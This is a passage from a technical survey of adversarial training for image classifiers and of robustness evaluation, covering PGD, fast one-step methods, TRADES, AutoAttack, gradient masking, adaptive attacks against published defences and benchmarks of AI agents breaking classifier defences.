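PGD training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation per update as ordinary training. An ordinary update uses one forward pass to compute the network's output and one backward pass to compute gradients. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, count eleven passes of each kind for PGD training, ten for the attack and one to update the weights. Training with a one-step attack uses only two of each.

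The CIFAR-10 table shows the problem with using FGSM to save computation during training. The wide network trained this way was 95.1% accurate under FGSM, higher than on clean images, but 0.0% accurate under PGD.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had reported the same oddity on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, on batches in which half the images were one-step adversarial examples. When FGSM generated those examples, the network reached 76.6% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images at a budget of 8/255. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and that change is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from it.

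Their remedy was a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, so it doesn't use the correct label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under this attack, which showed that label leaking had stopped. But under a many-step version of the attack, a network trained this way had 3.0% accuracy, compared with 1.8% for an undefended one. Label leaking is therefore a useful warning sign, but stopping it doesn't make a network robust.

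Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained this more fully in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). A network can achieve a low loss on one-step adversarial examples either by becoming robust or by developing a sharply curved loss around each training image, so that the gradient there points towards a harmless change. Training rewards both outcomes equally, and the second is a form of gradient masking.

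If the explanation is right, one-step examples made on an adversarially trained network should be weak against other networks too, and they were. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples made on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those made on the adversarially trained Inception v3.

Tramèr and colleagues then designed an attack that leaves the curved region before it computes a gradient:

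x′ = x + α · sign(z)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ L(θ, x′, y))

Here z is random noise, and α is smaller than ε. In the ImageNet tests α was half of ε, so each pixel first moved half the budget in a random direction and then half the budget along the gradient. Adding this random step to the least-likely-class attack, at a budget of 16/256, raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so the network's gradient at the original image was a worse first step than a random direction.

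An MNIST network trained on the attack with the random step added had over 90% accuracy against that same attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. The researchers' own solution was to include adversarial examples made on other models, because the network being trained can't weaken those examples.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training often works for a while and then fails suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. The network's accuracy under PGD tracks its accuracy under FGSM for much of the run, then falls to almost zero, often within a single epoch. Meanwhile, FGSM accuracy rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy, which changes little. A developer who plots only clean and FGSM accuracy would think training had suddenly improved.

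A collapsed network's FGSM accuracy can also rise as the attack gets larger. A network that Teymourian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 had an FGSM accuracy of 38.2% at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the attack budget, and under PGD the network had 0.2% accuracy even at 3/255. The researchers call this pattern epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training on perturbations of one fixed, fairly large size.

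A decade earlier, Kurakin and colleagues had similarly found that one-step training at a fixed ε gave robustness only at that ε, so they recommended drawing ε at random for each image.

### Cheaper training that avoids the collapse

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses each backward pass to compute both the gradient for changing the images and the gradient for updating the weights. The method repeats each batch several times, typically eight, and carries the image changes over from one repetition to the next. To limit the total computation, it divides the number of epochs by the number of repetitions.

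Wong and colleagues suspected that "free" training worked mainly because its attacks started away from the clean image. Their "fast" method starts from a random point within the perturbation budget, takes one FGSM step and projects the result back into the budget. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Every run in the table also used two general training speedups, a cyclic learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic.

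| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free", each batch repeated 8 times | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

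The failure at 16/255 makes sense given where the pixels end up. From any starting point between −8/255 and +8/255, a step of 16/255 reaches or passes the edge of the budget, so projection puts every pixel on the edge and all the changes have the same size, as in plain FGSM. With a step of 10/255, about five pixels in eight land on the edge, and the rest end up between 2/255 and 8/255 from their original values. The random-step attack of Tramèr and colleagues produces less variety because, with α at half the budget, each pixel ends either on the edge or at its original value.

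In Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training scored 4.6 points higher than fast training under the same test, although they describe fast training as just as effective. Fast training took less than a fifth of the time.

The reliability of fast training is a bigger concern. When Teymourian and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.48% on one 18-layer network and 0.00% on a wider one. On a second 18-layer network, accuracy averaged 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01, as would happen if one run succeeded and two collapsed. A single good run is therefore poor evidence that the method is reliable on a given network.

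Researchers have proposed many repairs:

- Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, monitor PGD accuracy during training and switch to PGD training when it drops. The monitoring takes up much of the time saved.
- Liu and colleagues spread a many-step attack over consecutive epochs, with one step in each. On CIFAR-10, this cut training time by up to 76%, at a cost of less than 3.78% in test accuracy.
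- GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby disagree. This directly discourages the curvature that misleads one-step attacks.
- N-FGSM starts from noise of up to twice the budget and leaves out the projection, so the training changes vary more and can exceed ε.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the size of the step during training. It compares the slope of the loss at the end of the attack's step with the slope at the beginning. If the loss is close to a straight line, the two are about equal and a long step is safe. If the slope has fallen away, the step has probably overshot. With v as a running average of the ratio between them, the largest step for the next batch is

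α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

When v is 1 or more, the method uses a step of 2ε. At ε = 8/255, a ratio of 0.5 gives a step of about 10/255, and a ratio of 0 gives about 5/255. Each pixel then gets its own random step between 0 and α*, which adds variety. The measurement adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients, except that one backward pass must go one layer further to reach the input. The angle between the two gradients can also be used to detect a coming collapse. In one FGSM run, it began to change about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

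The following results from Teymourian and colleagues are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on one 18-layer network.

| Training | Forward + backward passes per update | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 + 1 | 92.94% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 2 + 2 | 83.80% | 0.00% |
| "Free" | 1 + 1, each batch repeated 8 times | 77.53% | 42.23% |
| Fast | 2 + 2 | 82.61% | 42.48% |
| N-FGSM | 2 + 2 | 79.05% | 43.95% |
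| SORA | 2 + 2 | 79.90% | 43.83% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 + 11 | 79.37% | 46.15% |

SORA only tied with N-FGSM here, and it used its maximum step for almost the whole run. It did better on harder data. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, SORA kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM kept 1.90% and fast training 1.03%. The older "free" method came close to SORA, with 31.62%, but its clean accuracy was 14.5 points lower.

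Some of the gap on PathMNIST comes from using settings tuned for CIFAR-10. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its PGD accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, against 45.56% for SORA. The same change lowered N-FGSM's PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. SORA's main advantage is that the same settings work in most cases, but N-FGSM did better with a wide network on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, scoring 16.58% under AutoAttack against SORA's 14.31%.

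*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network, data and training schedule. It concludes that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Whether this holds depends on which PGD result the one-step methods are compared with. Plain PGD training reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. It reached 50.49% with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. The higher figure seems the fairer comparison because Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method.

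Even so, the best one-step methods came close. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, reached 50.10% in 2,937 seconds, compared with 7,027 seconds for PGD training with weight averaging. N-FGSM reached 47.77% in 1,941 seconds. GradAlign did about as well as N-FGSM but took 5,612 seconds, so there is little reason to choose it over PGD.

### TRADES

PGD training asks the network to give attacked images the correct label. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates this into two demands. The network should label clean images correctly, and it should give nearly the same output when an attacker changes them. The loss for each image is

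L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes. L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they agree. The attack uses PGD to maximise this divergence. It has to start from a slightly altered image because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

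The weight β sets how heavily the loss penalizes inconsistent predictions. As an invented example, suppose a two-class classifier could end up in either of the states below.

| Probability of the correct class | Loss with β = 0.5 | Loss with β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on the clean image, 0.40 on the attacked one | 0.38 | 3.41 |
| 0.60 on the clean image, 0.55 on the attacked one | 0.51 | 0.54 |

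At β = 0, the loss is the same as in ordinary training. At β = 0.5, it is lower for the network that is confident on the clean image, even though the attack changes that network's answer. At β = 6, it is lower for the more cautious network, whose answer the attack does not change. This caution lowers accuracy on clean images, because a network whose outputs must change slowly has more trouble separating similar images of different classes.

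Teymourian and colleagues used β = 6, the value that Zhang and colleagues recommend for CIFAR-10. On the 18-layer network in the table above, TRADES had 78.45% clean accuracy and 46.50% under AutoAttack, both within a point of ten-step PGD training. On a wider network, its accuracy was 0.6 points higher than PGD training's under AutoAttack and 2.9 points lower on clean images. At this setting, TRADES strikes a slightly different balance between clean accuracy and robustness but isn't a clear improvement. Its practical benefit is that a developer can adjust that balance by changing β.

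### Choosing the settings

The best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) often comes before the end of training. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured accuracy on them under ten steps of PGD, and kept the checkpoint with the highest score. This method can recover a network from before the collapse, which probably explains why plain FGSM training scored 37.28% under AutoAttack in their benchmark but zero in Teymourian and colleagues' tests. It also helps with robust overfitting, a slower decline in robustness on unseen images that affects PGD training too.

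The starting values below are for ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10.

| Setting | Starting value | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8/255, or whatever the threat model specifies | Too large: the network gives every image the same label. Too small: robust accuracy is high at the training budget but drops sharply before the budget in the threat model. |
| Attack steps | 7 to 10 | Accuracy is much lower under 50 steps with restarts than under the training attack. |
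| Step size | 2/255 for PGD, 10/255 for one step from a random start | Too small: the loss is still climbing quickly at the attack's last step. Too large, in one-step training: PGD accuracy collapses while FGSM accuracy jumps. |
| Loss | Cross-entropy on attacked images, or TRADES with β = 6 | β too high: clean accuracy falls below what the application needs. β too low: attacks often change the predicted label. |
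| Stopping rule | Keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images | The final network is clearly less robust than an earlier checkpoint. |

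## How to test a retrained classifier

PGD accuracy on held-out images is good enough for choosing a checkpoint, but it doesn't establish how robust the chosen network is. Training has adapted the network to that attack, and the best score among many checkpoints is probably due partly to luck. The final test needs stronger and more varied attacks, run on images that weren't used for training or selection.

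### The test in order

1. Fix the threat model. State the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge precisely enough for someone else to prove the claim wrong. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. They advise against capping the attacker's computing time. If a defence only makes each adversarial example take ten seconds to find instead of one, the classifier is no more robust.

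2. Attack the final model with full knowledge. The target is everything between the input and the label, including any preprocessing, added noise or second model. The attacks have to start afresh, because accuracy on stored examples from earlier rounds can be far too high. If the defender changes anything afterwards, the test starts again.

3. Run a strong standard set of attacks, normally AutoAttack. This catches the most common mistakes and makes the result comparable with published ones.

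4. Design an adaptive attack, aimed at whatever distinguishes this defence from an ordinary network.

5. Count the worst result for each image across the clean test and every attack from steps 3 and 4.

6. Report the curve. Give robust accuracy at a range of budgets, from zero to well past the one in the threat model, and state how many images the test used.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

The result of a PGD test depends on the step size and the loss, and a poor choice of either makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that nobody has to make these choices. It consists of four attacks:

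- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and raises the usual cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set intervals it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
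- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, again for nine classes.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the classifier's outputs, with up to 5,000 queries per image, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

The second loss is needed because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident network. Suppose the correct class has a score of 10 and the next two classes have 7 and 4. The network gives the correct class a probability of about 95%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but the probability of the correct class then rounds to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, so it gives PGD no direction to move in.

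The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example it is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score. The targeted version replaces the highest other score with the score of the chosen wrong class and slightly changes the denominator.

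Croce and Hein found that almost all the gradients of a published CIFAR-10 defence were zero, so PGD achieved little. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

The choice of loss also mattered more than the step size across the 43 ℓ∞ defences compared. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD, which sets the step size automatically. With DLR, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered APGD's estimate by more than five points, while the automatic step size lowered the estimates by about one or two.

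AutoAttack combines four attacks because one that is weak against one classifier may be strong against another. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 of the models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence. Six years later, *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as widely accepted.

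### Counting the worst result for each image

Suppose a test set has ten images, and the classifier labels all of them correctly except image 10 when there is no attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 3, attack B on images 3 to 5, and attack C on image 6.

| Attack | Images newly misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 90% |
| A alone | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| B alone | 3, 4, 5 | 60% |
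| C alone | 6 | 80% |
| Worst result for each image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 30% |

A paper that reported the lowest single figure would give 60%, twice the robust accuracy of 30%. The real attacker can choose a different attack for each image, so the minimum has to come before the average. If c(i, a) is 1 when the classifier labels image i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise, then for n images

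robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ c(i, a)

The incorrect version, minₐ (1/n) Σᵢ c(i, a), is never lower than this and is usually higher. Attack C finds an image that both stronger attacks missed, so it is worth running even though it looks weak on its own.

AutoAttack saves time by running each attack only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks. In the example, A would run on nine images, B on the remaining six and C on the remaining four. This takes 19 runs instead of 27 and gives the same final result.

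Robust accuracy also has a sampling error, because the test images are only a sample of those the classifier might meet. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the usual 95% margin is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 70% measured on 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.8 percentage points. With 10,000 images, the margin is about ±0.9 points. Many evaluations use 1,000 images to save time, so small gaps between two papers' results are often within sampling error.

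Testing two classifiers on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, only the first classifier stays correct under attack on 30, only the second does on 10, and both succeed or both fail on the rest. The first is then two percentage points better, with a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, although each classifier's own accuracy may have a margin of ±2.8 points.

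The margin of error accounts only for the choice of images. A stronger attack could lower the figure but not raise it, and results also vary between training runs.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur when gradient attacks work properly. Each one has a simple check.

| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks succeed more often than many-step attacks | Run FGSM and PGD at the same budget and compare. |
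| Attacks without access to the model succeed more often than white-box attacks | Run a query-only attack, and transfer examples from other networks. |
| A very large budget still leaves some images correctly classified | Raise the budget until the attacker can replace the whole image. Accuracy should reach 0%. |
| Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks found none | For images that survived PGD, try 100,000 or more random points within the budget. |
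| A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful | Plot accuracy against the budget and look for flat or rising stretches. |

A many-step white-box attack with a large budget can do everything a weaker attack can, so if it fools the classifier less often, its search has failed. This happened with thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack. But examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 67%, so the white-box attack had missed adversarial examples that a much less informed attacker could find.

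Two networks described earlier show the last sign. It is clear in the network with epsilon overfitting, whose accuracy rose as the budget grew, and weaker in the network retrained on generated pairs, whose accuracy hardly fell.

Passing all five checks is reassuring but does not prove that a classifier is robust. Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may not cover every case of masking, and a defence can also withstand the standard attacks but fail against one designed for it.

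### What adaptive attacks did to published defences

To design an adaptive attack, the attacker first works out why ordinary attacks fail on a particular defence. If a preprocessing step has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the defence normally but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). JPEG compression, for example, changes an image only slightly, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the compression did nothing. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.

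Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA and tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine were presented as robust against white-box attackers, without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | replaces pixel values with rows of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
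| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs with unusual distances to their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | compresses images or rebuilds them from clean patches | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the input towards a more probable image | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
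| Defense-GAN | replaces the input with a generated image | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | trains on many-step attacks | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on examples from an earlier model and on one-step attacks | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The budgets and datasets differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Some developers also proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but the table gives the results without it. A later attack by Jalal and colleagues brought Defense-GAN's result below the 55% reported here.

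PGD adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack, close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported, and they had already run all the checks for masking. The other defense that withstood the attacks, cascade adversarial training (a different method from the model cascades described earlier), is more relevant to retraining in rounds. It generates many-step examples on one finished model and adds them to the training data of the next, whose other adversarial examples are all one-step. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce its accuracy below the claimed figure, because its developers had used a strong attack and reported a low number. But its 15% accuracy is for a budget of only 0.015, at which PGD training kept over 70%.

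The failures had ordinary causes. Stochastic activation pruning had been tested with a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%. The developers of random resizing had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues ran one, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. This rule is worth copying for any randomised classifier, because it removes the suspicion that the attacker just retried until one random draw fooled the classifier.

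After this, researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but one-third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). They re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated every one, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Most gave no more protection than the undefended or baseline model.

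The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence would fail. However, they were chosen before the researchers knew which attacks would work, and none was left out afterwards. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the attack was effective, and the developers of the other didn't reply.

No new techniques were necessary. The original evaluations had typically reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues recommend the following:

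- Start with plain gradient descent on the whole defence, and add complications only when it fails.
- Find the one or two components that provide the apparent protection, and aim at those.
- Choose a loss whose increase really brings the attack closer to success. With a poor loss, even a perfect search can end at an image that the classifier still gets right.
- Try several search methods, including ones that don't use gradients.

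"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences it studied. Step 4 therefore takes real thought, and a pass is only as convincing as the effort put into the attacks. It helps to describe the attacks that failed as well as the best one, so that readers can judge what remains untried.

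Adding a new defence to adversarial training often reduced robustness. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the attack of Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, lower than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in many of the combinations they tested. If the added component weakens the attack that generates the training examples, the network trains only on easy examples and doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks. A defender who adds anything to adversarial training should therefore also report results for adversarial training alone under the same attacks.

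A defense can still look much stronger when it is tested against an attacker who doesn't know about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports tests of JPEG compression on web-shop pages shown to an AI agent. Accuracy was 40.0% (confidence interval 28.3% to 51.7%) against an attacker who didn't know about the compression, and 8.3% (1.7% to 16.7%) against one who did. The test was small, so the intervals are wide, but they don't overlap.

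### Where AutoAttack overestimates

Developers who know that others will run AutoAttack may end up with defences that resist that attack in particular. To limit this, *RobustBench* excludes from its leaderboard classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that behave randomly, or that solve an optimisation problem for every input. All three properties make standard attacks fail without necessarily improving robustness, and no standard test works well for all of them. The leaderboard's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. They also publish a warning when AutoAttack's result looks unreliable, and invite others to submit stronger attacks.

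AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some defences. The RobustBench leaderboard lists both accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy under any known attack. The table below gives both figures for four CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of about 8/255. The last column gives the lowest known accuracy of each underlying network without the added defence.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best attack known | Network without the addition |
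|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the larger of two networks | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on the smaller of two networks | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | not listed |

MeanSparse removes small variations around the mean from a trained network's internal values. BPDA combined with APGD found adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed. The neural ODE defence passes the image's features through a differential equation, and an attack transferred from the original network defeated it on many more images than AutoAttack had. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump and an attacker can't use the gradients. Its accuracy under attack fell after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD-CE.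 On another network with the same defence, the adaptive attack of Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

In the first three rows, the additions seem to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6, 1.0 and 4.7 points. Under the best known attacks, shown in the last column, the same networks are 0.6, 2.1 and 2.4 points less robust than they are without the additions, though the 0.6-point difference is too small to mean much. The larger MeanSparse network would have ranked first on the leaderboard by its AutoAttack score, which the automatic warning didn't mark as suspect.

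These overestimates are the exception. For most of the adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard, the two columns agree or differ by a few hundredths of a point. AutoAttack seems reliable for ordinary networks trained in ordinary ways, but a network with an unusual component needs an adaptive attack and at least one attack transferred from the same network without that component. A new classifier will probably need its own test in any case, since the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ leaderboard all date from 2018 to 2024, according to *VanillaBench*.

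### More than one budget and norm

Scionis and colleagues argue that even a perfect attack would measure robustness incompletely if it ran at only one budget and in one norm. The ranking changes described earlier support testing at several budgets, although the effect under ℓ∞ is milder than those changes might suggest. Above the standard budget, the researchers saw only one pair of defences swap places, so most of the changes probably happen at smaller budgets, where differences in clean accuracy matter more.

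The choice of norm matters more. The results below are for three of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, each under the strongest version of their own attack set. The ℓ1 norm is again the sum of the absolute changes.

| Norms used in training | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | ℓ1 budget of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| ℓ1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

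The first network does clearly better in the usual ℓ∞ test, but concentrating the change on fewer pixels defeats it almost completely. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the training norm, because the networks also differ in architecture and training data, but it does show that a good ℓ∞ result guarantees little about robustness to other small changes.

Talluri (*AUTO-ART*, 2026) reports a similar pattern for ten leaderboard models. Their robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several norms than under ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst norm. The gap between the average and the worst norm is therefore 11.2 points, although the abstract gives it as 23.5.

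These figures deserve less weight than those of Scionis and colleagues. The size of such a drop depends on which budgets the tester treats as equivalent across norms, and most of the attacks were older, single attacks. The model table also contains errors. For example, it lists 64.58% for a WideResNet-28-10, but RobustBench gives that figure for a much larger network from the same paper and 60.73% for the WideResNet-28-10.

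Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank defences without choosing a budget. They draw a curve for an imaginary best classifier, which takes as large a change to fool on each image as the most robust real classifier in the comparison for that image. The index is the area under a classifier's curve divided by the area under the imaginary classifier's curve.

The area under the curve is the average of d over all images, where d is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier get an image wrong. If the classifier already gets the image wrong, d is zero. An invented test on three images shows the calculation, with distances in units of 1/255.

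| | Classifier P | Classifier Q | Imaginary best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Image 2 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Image 3 | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 33 | 30 | 39 |
| Index | 85% | 77% | 100% |

P has the higher index, but under attack at a budget of 8/255 it classifies only two of the three images correctly, while Q classifies all three correctly. P's advantage comes from one image that it classifies correctly up to 20/255. Q is the better choice for a defender whose threat model stops at 8/255, and at large enough budgets the perturbation may change an image's true label anyway. The index is useful when the relevant budget is unknown, but it doesn't replace the curve. It also depends on which classifiers are compared, because adding a better one lowers the others' scores.

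The index also shows that the norm matters for the real CIFAR-10 networks. The ℓ∞-trained network in the earlier table scores 87.7% under ℓ∞, ranking first of 20, but only 25.5% under ℓ1.

AutoAttack is still useful alongside the new attack set. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, the new set matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 classifiers held back for testing, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. Under ℓ2, the new set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 and was ahead by an average of 1.5 points. The new set contains only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't fairly test defences with masked gradients. It seems best to run AutoAttack at the threat model's budget and use the distance-finding attacks for the rest of the curve.

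The curves can also save computing time. More attack effort can only lower a classifier's curve, so if a candidate's curve after a quick test is already below an established classifier's curve after a thorough one, the defender can reject the candidate without testing it further.

### AI agents as attackers

Designing adaptive attacks has been specialist work, but AI agents can now do part of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models could break published defences on their own. One part of the benchmark uses clean teaching exercises, and the other uses researchers' original code.

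| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Success rates were already rising quickly. A few months earlier, the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had reported a best result of 21% on real defences. The models in the table are now well over a year old, and coding agents have improved a lot since, so current success rates are probably much higher.

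The first version also describes the test, which has 24 exercises and 51 implementations of real defences. An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean figure. This rule can count a defence as broken even if its claims were true. For instance, the "free" adversarial training network on RobustBench would count as broken because its accuracy falls from 86.11% on clean images to 41.47% under AutoAttack, although much of its robustness is real.

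Many of the agents' failures had nothing to do with robustness. The best single agent in the first version got only 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, and could compute gradients for 22. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Some defences had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the attack paper didn't noticeably improve its results.

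A defender can therefore learn something from an agent's success but very little from its failure. The attempts are worth making because they cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version, and the defender can easily verify any adversarial example the agent finds by running the classifier on it.

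## What raises robust accuracy, and what it costs in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench lists more networks for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 than for any other adversarial test, so its table for that test is the best record of how robust accuracy has risen. The rows below show the main steps in that rise. Robust accuracy here means the lowest accuracy under any known attack. In a network's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is how many times wider its layers are than a basic network's.

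| Year | Main change | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | extra photographs and a larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
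| 2024 | 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The TRADES figure is for a slightly smaller budget, about 7.9/255. The table leaves out MeanSparse because it doesn't improve on the 2024 network under the best known attacks.

At least one published result is higher than the one in the last row. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy, although one of its tables gives the robust figure as 74.94%. The network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. The model isn't on the leaderboard, so the robust figure comes only from the researchers' own run of AutoAttack.

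### Data, network size and training method

Most steps in the table changed several things at once. TRADES seems to have added nine points of robust accuracy on the same architecture, but RobustBench lists a network that reached 53.42% with PGD training stopped early. Although that network was wider, early stopping may still explain much of the gain credited to the TRADES loss.

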